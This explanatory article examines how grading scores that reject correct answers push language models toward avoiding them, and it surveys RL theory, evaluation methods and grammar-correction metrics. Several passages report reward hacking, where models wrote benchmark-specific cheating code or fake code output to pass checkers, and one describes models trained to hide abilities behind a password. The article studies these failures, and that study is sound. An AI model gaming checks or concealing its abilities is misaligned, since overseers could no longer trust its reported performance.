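# How scores that undervalue correct behaviour shape what learned systems avoid

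## How a score can teach a system to avoid correct answers

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing among likely continuations. If asked for one divided by two, it may answer "1/2" or "0.5", and both are right. A grading program that compares the answer character by character with a stored "0.5" marks "1/2" wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give this example in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in the training of language models.

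When a scorer wrongly marks down one correct answer, the model loses one mark. But developers use these marks to train models and choose between them, so if the scorer always marks down the same kind of correct answer, models can stop giving it. Versions of this problem occur in grammar correction, text simplification, question answering, mathematics, programming and the rating of chatbot replies.

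### Terms

A *score* is any procedure that grades outputs automatically, such as a metric, a benchmark, a suite of software tests, an answer checker, or a learned reward model (a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer). Many scores compare the output with a *reference*, an example answer written by a human. Most tasks have more valid answers than anyone will write down, so a valid answer may not be among the references. A score's *coverage* is the probability that a valid answer is among the references it uses.

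A *false negative* is a correct output that the score rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong output that it accepts. Either kind can be random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among equally correct outputs, it occurs regardless of what the question or the output looks like. A *systematic error* depends on such features, as when a checker rejects fractions or answers in English. A system can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error, but not a random one. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that this difference affects the outcome of training more than the error rate does.

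An *undervalued behaviour* is correct by the standard of the task, but the score marks it wrong or gives it no reward. *Learned avoidance* occurs when a system produces such a behaviour less often than it could because training or selection favoured something else. Alternatively, the system may have an *ability limit*, meaning that it cannot produce the behaviour, or cannot tell when it is appropriate, and would fail under any score. Both can lead to the same outputs, so telling them apart requires causal tests.

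### Three routes from a score to behaviour

A score can most directly teach a system to avoid correct answers when the system is trained on that score. In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces outputs, each output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. When the score is simply right or wrong, the program or model that assigns it is called the *verifier*.

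A score can also eliminate correct behaviour without any training, when developers use it to choose which system to keep. Take two systems that always answer correctly. One writes only in a style that earns credit 90% of the time. The other splits its answers evenly between that style and a second, equally correct one that earns credit 60% of the time. The first system scores 90 and the other 75, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring system discards the second style. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve repeat this kind of selection to improve computer programs by their measured score. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a public leaderboard works in a similar way, becoming part of the training signal once developers try to climb it.

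The third route is slower and harder to see. Before developers build a model at full size, they often choose its architecture, training method and data by scoring small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examines one such procedure, in which researchers train two small models on different collections of text and use their ranking on a benchmark to predict the ranking of two large ones. If one collection contains more of the undervalued style, the small model trained on it may score lower for that reason, and developers then leave that collection out of the large model's training data. The word *selection* covers both this route and the previous one, since in both developers choose by score, even when no model trains on the score.

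How strongly selection affects models in practice is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of it by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. If developers were tuning models to the first group, or reporting selectively, the models should look more capable on those benchmarks. The comparison found no statistically significant evidence of that. However, it tested for inflated total scores, and a model could lose one unrewarded habit without its totals changing much.

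### The size of the effect

For direct training, one can calculate how much a given difference in acceptance should matter. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the system does not chase reward without limit. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives to an output $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the probability after training, $r(y)$ for the expected reward, and $b$ for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

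$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe $b$ as an exchange rate, the extra reward needed to justify a given departure from the starting distribution.

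The best policy, meaning the best set of output probabilities, follows in two steps, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out compactly. Require the probabilities to sum to one, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce it, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

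Then solve for $\pi(y)$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{b}\right),$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. It reached control theory and reinforcement learning well before language models, and research on those largely rediscovered it, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts.

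Now return to the two styles. Both are always correct, the starting model uses each half the time, the score accepts the first 90% of the time and the second 60%, and $b$ is 0.1. Because the marks vary from answer to answer, what counts is the average mark, 0.9 against 0.6; *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats noisy rewards in the same way. The constant $Z$ cancels in a ratio:

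$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{first})}{\pi^*(\text{second})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{0.9-0.6}{0.1}\right) = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

The second style ends up with one answer in 21, a little under 5%, even though its answers were always correct and the score accepted most of them. The drop is this steep because linear differences in reward turn into exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Halving $b$ to 0.05 raises the ratio from 20 to about 400. If the score had instead rejected a quarter of answers at random in both styles, the split would have stayed at 50/50.

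The 5% figure assumes that the system cannot foresee which answers the score will reject. If the checker wrongly rejects answers only when they contain stray spaces, the system can foresee this and learns to leave out the spaces. It keeps the 60% of second-style answers and the 90% of first-style answers that pass, so the second style falls only to about 40% of the total. The system learns to avoid whatever feature best predicts rejection, which may be narrower than the behaviour an observer had in mind.

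In a more realistic version of the example, the starting model uses each style 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer, which the score always rejects, the other 20%.

| Penalty strength $b$ | First style (90% accepted) | Second style (60% accepted) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 38.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 71.8% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |

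In the bottom row, true accuracy has risen from 80% to nearly 100%, but one of the two correct styles has almost disappeared. A developer who tracks accuracy would see only the improvement. A stronger penalty would have preserved the style, but also many wrong answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the aim of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

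### Why a missing reward can act as a penalty

A score of zero can make an answer less likely, even though zero is not a punishment. Probabilities sum to one, so when one output becomes more likely, the combined probability of the others falls. Some widely used training algorithms also compare answers directly. They draw a group of answers to the same question and give each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

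In a group of four answers, two are in the first style and receive a reward of 1. One is correct but in the second style, and it receives 0. The last is wrong and also receives 0. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the first two answers and −1 for the other two. The correct answer in the second style therefore receives the same downward push as the wrong one.

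*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this to natural selection: types of answer that score above the current average become more common, and those below it become rarer, however good they are in absolute terms. In the paper's basic model, even when several correct types score equally well, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the rest. This complicates any diagnosis, because a correct type of answer can disappear even when the score treats it fairly. The formula above implies instead that equal rewards leave the starting proportions unchanged. The two results are compatible because the formula describes the best policy under a penalty for drifting, and the paper's basic model has no such penalty.

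If every answer in the group scores the same, all 1 or all 0, every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the update then vanishes, leaving only the penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled 512 answers per problem from a small mathematics model and collected 190 problems that the model had either always or never solved. On these problems, the learning signal disappeared and the penalty dominated the updates. A score that rejects every correct answer to some kind of question therefore provides no learning signal there, so it does not teach the system to avoid those answers. Avoidance can develop only if the system already produces the undervalued behaviour sometimes and can also do something else that scores better.

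Egashira and colleagues observed this in a controlled experiment. They trained two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common typesetting mark for displayed formulas. Training first removed the mark and then improved the arithmetic, and final accuracy was close to that reached with a faultless checker. When a harsher checker rejected everything in English, OLMo began inserting repetitive English words that interfered with language-detection software, and Qwen switched to Chinese. Qwen could write English, so its switch was learned avoidance.

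The second checker's false negative rate started near 100% and then fell quickly because the models stopped producing the correct answers it rejected. The checker itself was still just as faulty. For the same reason, an audit of a score may find few errors if it only uses outputs from a system already trained on that score.

### Unrewarded work in management and economics

Management scholars described the human version of this problem decades ago. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which updates a 1975 article, argues that people seek out what earns rewards, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". For example, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. One insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid ones mostly kept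 quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames, among other things, a fascination with simple "objective" criteria and the greater visibility of some parts of a job. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the insurance case illustrates how a measure that misses errors in one direction can teach people to err in that direction.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks, with a personal burden that depends on the total. Higher pay for one task then pulls attention away from the others. The paper opens with a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing as a result. The model partly supports the critics. The harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable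 one should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best. A large $b$ in the formula similarly weakens the incentive, but it also leads to more wrong answers, as the table shows.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. A worker has limited attention to divide among tasks, while a trained model has limited probability to divide among outputs. Also, the tasks that suffer in the economists' model are ones nobody can measure well, but a checker that rejects "1/2" registers the answer and marks it wrong, which is worse than overlooking it.

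In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argued against Kerr that organisations often have contradictory goals, and that rewards that seem inconsistent can be a sensible way to serve them. Similarly, a developer may want answers in a single format because other software has to read them. The format is then part of the task, so a score that rejects other formats doesn't undervalue correct behaviour.

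### The difference from gaming a score

Most writing on faulty scores is about the opposite failure, in which a system learns to produce wrong or worthless outputs that the score accepts. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, for example, language models repeatedly rewrote programs, and a new version replaced the old one when it scored better. Some of the winning programs checked for the benchmark's exact settings, ran well under those, and were slow or wrong elsewhere. Selection by score was enough to produce this cheating without anyone asking for it. Thirty percent of the improvements on the benchmark did not carry over to other settings.

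A system games a score by exploiting its false positives, which are bad outputs that score well, and a careful reader can find these. False negatives, which are correct outputs that score badly, can instead teach the system to avoid correct answers. Reading the system's outputs may not reveal this avoidance, because the avoided answers are missing and the remaining outputs may all be fine.

Gaming can also damage accuracy far more than false negatives do. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker accept any answer containing the word "python", OLMo learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. False negatives in their experiments mostly just slowed training. Gupta and Joshi say that, in general, false negatives remove learning signal but do not reward wrong behaviour, though they add that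 false negatives from real checkers can also lower final accuracy.

That is reassuring only where the system has another correct answer to move to, as it does with sums. The result is worse if every alternative is wrong or uncertain. Suppose a model does not know the answer to a question, and the score gives nothing for admitting it. If a guess would be right one time in five, and the model starts out admitting ignorance half the time, then by the same formula, with $b$ at 0.1, it ends up admitting ignorance 12% of the time, and four out of five of the guesses that replace those admissions are wrong.

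## How to tell learned avoidance from lack of ability

A model that almost never says "I don't know" may have learned that guessing scores better. It may also be unable to tell which of its answers are guesses, and its outputs would look the same. Whenever a system rarely does something that critics think it should do, at least four explanations compete with learned avoidance:

- The system has an ability limit.
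- The system imitates its training data. Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, so they rarely do what writers rarely do, whatever a later score rewards.
- The training method narrowed the system's outputs as a side effect. In Rad and colleagues' basic model, for instance, the most common correct type of answer drives out the others even when all earn the same reward.
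- The behaviour is right less often than the critics think, and the system is correct to leave it out. Judges who don't know which outputs came from the system can check this.

More than one of these can be true of the same system.

### What a system can do and what it does

How often a system can produce a behaviour is a different quantity from how often it does so when it can. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do.

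In an invented example, editors and a program revise the same sentences. The editors make a needed change in 60% of them and the program in 15%. The program drafts a list of candidate revisions before choosing one, and in 45% of sentences, all of which the editors changed, that list includes a valid change. Of the 45-point gap between the editors and the program, 15 points come from sentences where the list has no valid change, which may reflect a limit in ability. The other 30 come from sentences where the program listed a valid change but chose something else, which suggests it could have made the change.

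The 30-point gap could have causes other than learned avoidance, including luck. If every draft had a 15% chance of containing a valid change, a list of four independent drafts would contain one for 48% of sentences, since $1-0.85^4 \approx 0.48$, and the gap would mostly reflect the length of the list. The program may also be unable to tell the valid candidate from the bad ones, which is a lack of ability even though the right answer was on the list. If it learned from texts in which editors mostly left sentences alone, it would rank changes low even if no score had discouraged them. Training could also have concentrated its choices on a few common revisions. And if other editors would have left many of those sentences unchanged, the changes were optional and the true gap is smaller.

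The 15 points are no more conclusive, because a longer list might have held a valid change for some of those sentences too.

### Changing only the score

The most direct test is to train copies of one model on the same problems, with the same algorithm and for the same time, and change only the score. If the behaviour survives under a score that credits it and disappears under one that does not, the score caused the difference. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, which compared faulty checkers with a faultless one, used this design, as did several experiments on when models say "I don't know".

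The result can still be misleading, because long training under the new score may teach the system an ability it never had. In that case, it failed earlier because it lacked the ability. A score that credits the behaviour everywhere may also encourage the system to use it where it is wrong, so researchers have to count both appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also need several training runs under each score, since two runs can differ by chance.

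Researchers can make the test more demanding by varying how much the score undervalues the behaviour. In the earlier example of two equally common, equally correct styles, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the reward formula predicts that the disfavoured style will fall from 50% of answers to 27%, 12% or 5% if the score accepts it 10, 20 or 30 percentage points less often than the other. An ability limit or a habit copied from training data would not produce this graded decline. A flat response is harder to interpret, because the undervaluation may be too small to outweigh the penalty for drifting, or the system may have no better-scoring alternative.

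### Comparing a model before and after training

If a model often did something before training on a score and rarely does it afterwards, it evidently had the ability, and its pretraining data cannot explain the drop. But one answer per question is too crude a measure. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a small model solved 76.7% of problems from a mathematics competition at some point during reinforcement learning, but only 30% at the end. This gap may overstate the loss, because testing a model at many points also gives it many tries.

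Researchers therefore sample many answers before and after training and compute *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If each answer has probability $p$ of being correct,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, and a 92% chance in 256 tries. When $k$ is large, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries mostly shows whether the model can solve the problem at all, while at $k=1$ it shows how reliably the model does so.

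Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before reinforcement learning (base models) with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. In one of the team's own training runs, on olympiad-level mathematics, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

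| Stage of training | Correct in one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a 30-problem competition, the same base model solved 23 problems at least once. A version that another team had trained solved 19, all among those 23. Raising the randomness of a trained model's sampling to match the base model's did not close the gap, so lower randomness alone does not explain it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover. Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's one-try score by 2.1 points but lowered its 64-try score from 66.7% to 63.3%.

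Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already find, but can also make them unable to find some of those solutions. Three objections to this conclusion matter for the before-and-after test.

Base models may reach some correct answers by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a second model to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. On two competitions, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 tries, though it showed no advantage on a third test set with many physics problems. Yue and colleagues had checked for luck by hand. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model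 overtook the trained one after many tries in programming, where a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Luck probably inflates some of the base models' scores, particularly on competitions with short numerical answers, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Another objection is that total scores hide gains on individual problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The researchers then trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all of eight tries. On difficult tests, this raised the 256-try score above the base model's, whereas training on problems that the model already solved tended to lower it. The marking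 method stayed the same, so the choice of training problems caused the difference.

The third objection is that the base model may have failed because of how it formatted its answers. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a correct final answer marked anywhere in the response, the base model's scores rose on every test. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore came from putting answers where the checker searched for them.

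#### Lost or only made rare

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so training can make a correct answer extremely rare but not impossible. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers can therefore say only that a solution has become too rare to find in a given number of tries.

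By that standard, most abilities survive training. Wu and colleagues compared models problem by problem, mostly with a thousand or more tries each. One small trained model still solved 2,388 of the problems its base model had solved, lost 175 and gained 48. A larger one kept 2,418, lost 23 and gained 8. In a graph-colouring task, training raised one-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both versions reached 100% within 2,048 tries. In a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one try and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 tries the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%.

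Reinforcement learning can also work mostly by making a model succeed more often at problems it could already solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved each within 64 tries. However, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports programming skills that were almost absent before reinforcement learning and appeared after it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only when the starting model already reached some complete solutions. Extra teaching could create such solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved on them considerably.

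Models that use tools may gain more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching several times in sequence. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model gained five that the base model never solved in 64 tries, and lost one. The paper calls this a substantial expansion, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

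#### Why solutions disappear under a fair score

The verifiers in most of these studies checked only the final answer, so every correct way of reaching it earned equal credit. The losses therefore look like side effects of training rather than avoidance of something the score undervalued.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes a mechanism by which training can make a model stop producing a rare correct solution. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of tries and training draws eight answers at a time. All eight will be wrong 92% of the time, and such a group gives no direct signal in favour of the correct solution. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same model and can make the correct solution even rarer, until it never appears and so is never rewarded.

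Zhou tested this by keeping the verifier and changing the training method. On problems that the base model had failed in all of eight tries, the new method only kept the model close to its starting behaviour. Averaged over three runs, the model scored 29.0% with one try and 73.0% with 256 tries, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% under ordinary training. The paper's more detailed counts are less trustworthy, because it reports 654 lost problems among those the base model rarely solved but only 201 among all problems. Both counts cannot be right if they cover the same set.

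The before-and-after test has to account for these side effects. A drop in an undervalued behaviour is evidence of learned avoidance only if it is larger than the drop in another correct behaviour that was equally common at the start and that the score fully credits.

### Re-ranking candidates and restoring the behaviour

Researchers often cannot retrain a model or obtain its earlier version, but they can collect its candidate outputs and pick the one that scores highest on a given measure. This method is called oracle re-ranking, and studies of grammar correction and text simplification have used it. If re-ranking recovers the missing behaviour, the system was able to produce it.

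The oracle re-ranking score, however, may use human references that are unavailable to the system, so it can identify a good candidate when the system could not. Asking the system itself to choose from the list, with clear instructions, is a better test of whether it can recognise the right one. Failing to find a good candidate in the list is weak evidence of inability, because many candidate lists consist of near-copies of one output.

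One can also try to restore the behaviour with a prompt or a little training. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities by training the models without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, and training on one hidden ability could bring back others. Without good demonstrations, recovery was less reliable. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), mathematical skill that seemed lost similarly returned after training on answer format alone.

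Quick recovery is good evidence against an ability limit, but it doesn't show why the behaviour was rare. A prompt can also bring out a behaviour that is rare only because it was rare in the training data. The more training the recovery takes, the more likely it is that the system has learned the behaviour from scratch. Giving the same training to a model that never had the ability helps to distinguish recovery from new learning.

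Slow recovery is also ambiguous, because a system that avoids a behaviour for long enough may lose the ability to produce it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal information about those rules deteriorated only after much longer training. An attempt to restore a behaviour late in training could therefore fail even though the system first stopped using it for reasons unrelated to ability.

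### Patterns across questions and over time

Another test needs no access to the model's training. If a score causes avoidance, the system should avoid the behaviour most where the score accepts it least often. For example, if a checker accepts most correct fractions in arithmetic but few in algebra, a system that learned from it should avoid fractions more in algebra. A uniform inability to write fractions would not produce that difference.

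But the questions with the lowest acceptance may also be the hardest, or the ones where the behaviour is rarest in ordinary text. If Zhou's mechanism is right, training also harms solutions most when they were rare at the start, so it could produce the same pattern under a fair score. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing questions on which the starting model showed the behaviour equally often. They should also measure acceptance on outputs from people or from the starting model, since the trained system may have already stopped producing outputs that would be rejected.

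Finally, researchers can compare systems from before and after a benchmark starts to credit a behaviour. If later systems show more of it, the old score may have suppressed it. This test covers selection by developers, which laboratory experiments on a single model usually miss. But later systems also tend to be larger and to learn from newer data, and the complaints that led to the new score may have changed developers' priorities directly. Developers may also take years to respond, so a lack of early change is only weak evidence that the old score had no effect. The evidence for suppression is stronger if the newly credited behaviour increases faster than before, while similar behaviours whose credit stayed the same do not.

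## Grammar correction scored against a few reference answers

Grammar-correction programs fix errors in essays by people learning English. Researchers long compared these programs in public competitions called shared tasks, in which every team corrects the same unseen essays and one scorer grades the results. The programs of that period changed much less text than human correctors did, perhaps partly because the scoring gave credit only for corrections that one or two annotators had also made.

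### Scoring by edits

The scorer splits a correction into *edits*, each replacing one stretch of text with another, and compares them with an annotator's edits. *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) gives a learner's sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The annotator made three edits, changing "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems" and "has" to "have". Suppose a program makes only the first. Its *precision*, the share of its edits that match the annotator's, is 100%. Its *recall*, the share of the annotator's edits that it made, is one third.

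An F-score combines the two. If the annotator makes $G$ edits, the program makes $S$, and $T$ of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{G+S}, \qquad F_{0.5} = \frac{5T}{G+4S}.$$

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F0.5 gives more weight to precision. The program above scores 1/2 on F1 and 5/7 on F0.5, because F0.5 penalises it less for the two mistakes it missed.

The formulas also imply how confident a program should be before it makes another edit. An extra edit always adds one to $S$, but adds one to $T$ only if it matches. Over a large test set, the edit improves F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the program's current F1, and improves F0.5 if that chance is more than four fifths of the current F0.5. A program that scores 0.40 should therefore make edits with more than a 20% chance of matching under F1, but only those with more than a 32% chance under F0.5.

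An edit earns credit only if it matches a reference, and a valid edit may not match. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, show how two annotators corrected "This is especially to people who are overseas". One wrote "especially true for people" and the other "especially relevant to people". If a program writes "especially important for people", the number of edits it proposes ($S$) rises but the number that match a reference ($T$) does not, so the program scores lower than if it had left the mistake alone.

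### The change from F1 to F0.5

The 2013 shared task at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) scored systems with F1. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2013) report in *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* that seventeen teams corrected five types of error and one annotator supplied the references. In 2014 the organisers extended the task to 28 types of error, hired a second annotator and switched to F0.5. Ng and colleagues explain that they switched because people will accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are highly accurate, and a missed mistake bothers them less than a bad correction.

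The new formula, F0.5, rewards caution much more. In 2013 National Tsing Hua University came second, with 24% precision and 26% recall, but it would have come seventh under F0.5. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with 40% precision and 11% recall, would have risen from seventh to third.

Five teams entered under the same name in both years, which allows a rough check on whether programs then became more cautious:

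| Team | Precision 2013 | Recall 2013 | Precision 2014 | Recall 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 39% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| IIT Bombay | 28% | 5% | 31% | 1% |
| Macau | 28% | 18% | 31% | 14% |
| Nara | 27% | 19% | 22% | 29% |
| National Tsing Hua | 24% | 26% | 35% | 19% |

Bombay and Macau tuned their 2014 programs directly to F0.5, and both gained precision and lost recall. Cambridge did not tune to F0.5, and it tripled its recall and won on the official references. Teams in general did not become more cautious, and the median ratio of precision to recall fell from 3.7 to 2.2. The comparison is weak because the 2014 task covered more types of error and had a second set of references. But 15 of the 17 teams already had higher precision than recall in 2013, so the switch to F0.5 cannot have caused their caution.

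### How many valid corrections a sentence has

Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, collected corrections of the 50 essays in the 2014 test from ten annotators, including the two official ones. The number of edits per annotator ranged from 2,391 to 5,560. When they scored each annotator's corrections as if a program had produced them, the average F0.5 was only 0.46 against one other annotator, 0.57 against two, and 0.73 against all nine.

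Choshen and Abend tried to estimate how many valid corrections exist. They asked crowd workers for 50 corrections of each of 52 sentences, none longer than 15 words, and told them to correct only where necessary and not for style. One of the sentences whose corrections varied most was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease". The workers corrected it in 44 different ways, and the most common correction appeared only four times.

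Fifty answers cannot reveal every possible correction. The researchers therefore applied a statistical method that geneticists use to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered. It gave an average of 1,351 different corrections per sentence, most of them very rare:

| Corrections that would come from at least | Average number per sentence | Share of all corrections people write |
|---|---|---|
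| 1 person in 10 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 1 person in 100 | 8.7 | 58% |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 74 | 75% |
| Anyone at all | 1,351 | 100% |

Choshen and Abend had three annotators judge whether the crowd's corrections were valid, and found that rarity made little difference. Even the rarest were valid 78% of the time. If the same holds for corrections that the method inferred but nobody wrote, roughly 1,000 of the 1,351 are valid. The total of 1,351 is still the least certain figure in the study, since it is extrapolated from 50 answers per sentence. But the scoring problem depends mainly on a large share of the corrections people write falling outside the few common ones, and 50 answers are enough to show that.

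The researchers then simulated a perfect corrector, whose output for each sentence is a random draw from the estimated distribution of human corrections. Scored against two references per sentence, as in the 2014 competition, it gets an F0.5 of 0.42. Part of the shortfall is justified, because some of the crowd's corrections were invalid. The score is also lower than the 0.57 that Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged against two references, though those annotators corrected whole essays, while the crowd workers saw isolated short sentences.

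### Why more references or rescaling do not remove the bias

Collecting more references helps, but each one adds less than the last. A correction that one person in 1,000 would write has a 50% chance of appearing among 693 references. Choshen and Abend calculated that a perfect corrector's whole sentence would match at least one of 20 references about half the time, and that another reference would add only 0.4 percentage points. Even on a looser measure, which checks only whether the corrector changed the same words as an annotator, the score was just 0.54 with ten references.

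Bryant and Ng instead proposed dividing a program's score by a human's. Against nine references, the Cambridge program scored 0.53 and a human 0.73, so they credited the program with 74% of human performance. But low coverage most hurts correctors who attempt open-ended corrections, so dividing by the human score doesn't adjust for it fairly.

A hypothetical essay has 100 mistakes. Forty are simple, such as missing plural endings, which nearly everyone corrects the same way, so coverage is 80%. The other 60 are badly chosen words, for which coverage is 20%. One program corrects all 100 mistakes perfectly, and another corrects only the simple ones.

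| Program | Edits | Matching edits | F0.5 | F0.5 with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects all 100 mistakes | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Corrects the 40 simple mistakes | 40 | 32 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The program that leaves 60 mistakes in the essay wins. Rescaling by the perfect corrector's 0.44 would credit it with 140% of human performance.

In the real competition, a joint team from Columbia University and the University of Illinois built its 2014 program to correct only nine of the 28 types of error. It came second when scored against the official references, and first after the organisers added acceptable alternative answers that three teams, including this one, had proposed.

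Two programs from 2016 scored higher than Choshen and Abend's perfect corrector. One of them, described in *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz, 2016), was tuned directly on the competition's scorer and reached about 0.46. This is above the perfect corrector's crowd-based score of 0.42 but well below the 0.57 that Bryant and Ng's annotators reached, so whether programs had overtaken humans on this score depends on which humans they are compared with.

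### When it pays to leave a mistake alone

Choshen and Abend describe the choice a program faces when it suspects a mistake. Let $P(\text{detect})$ be the probability that the suspicion is right, and $P(\text{correct})$ the probability that there is a mistake and the program's best correction of it is valid. If the program leaves the text alone, its output matches the reference when there was no mistake after all, which has probability $1-P(\text{detect})$. If it makes the change, it earns credit only when the correction is valid and also appears among the references. Leaving the text alone is therefore the better choice for the score whenever

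$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{coverage} < 1 - P(\text{detect}).$$

Suppose the program is 80% sure that there is a mistake, its correction has a 60% chance of being valid, and coverage is 30%. Making the change earns credit with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, while doing nothing earns credit with probability $1-0.8=0.20$. A program that maximises its score therefore does nothing, even though the text has a 20% chance of being right if left alone and a 60% chance if changed. With full coverage, making the change would earn credit with probability 0.60, so the program should make it. The two options score equally when coverage is one third.

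A second version of the condition adds a penalty for wrong corrections, to represent scores that favour precision. If $\alpha$ is the size of this penalty relative to the reward for a right correction, the program should leave the text alone when

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{coverage} - \alpha\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{correct}) \times \text{coverage}\bigr) < 1 - P(\text{detect}).$$

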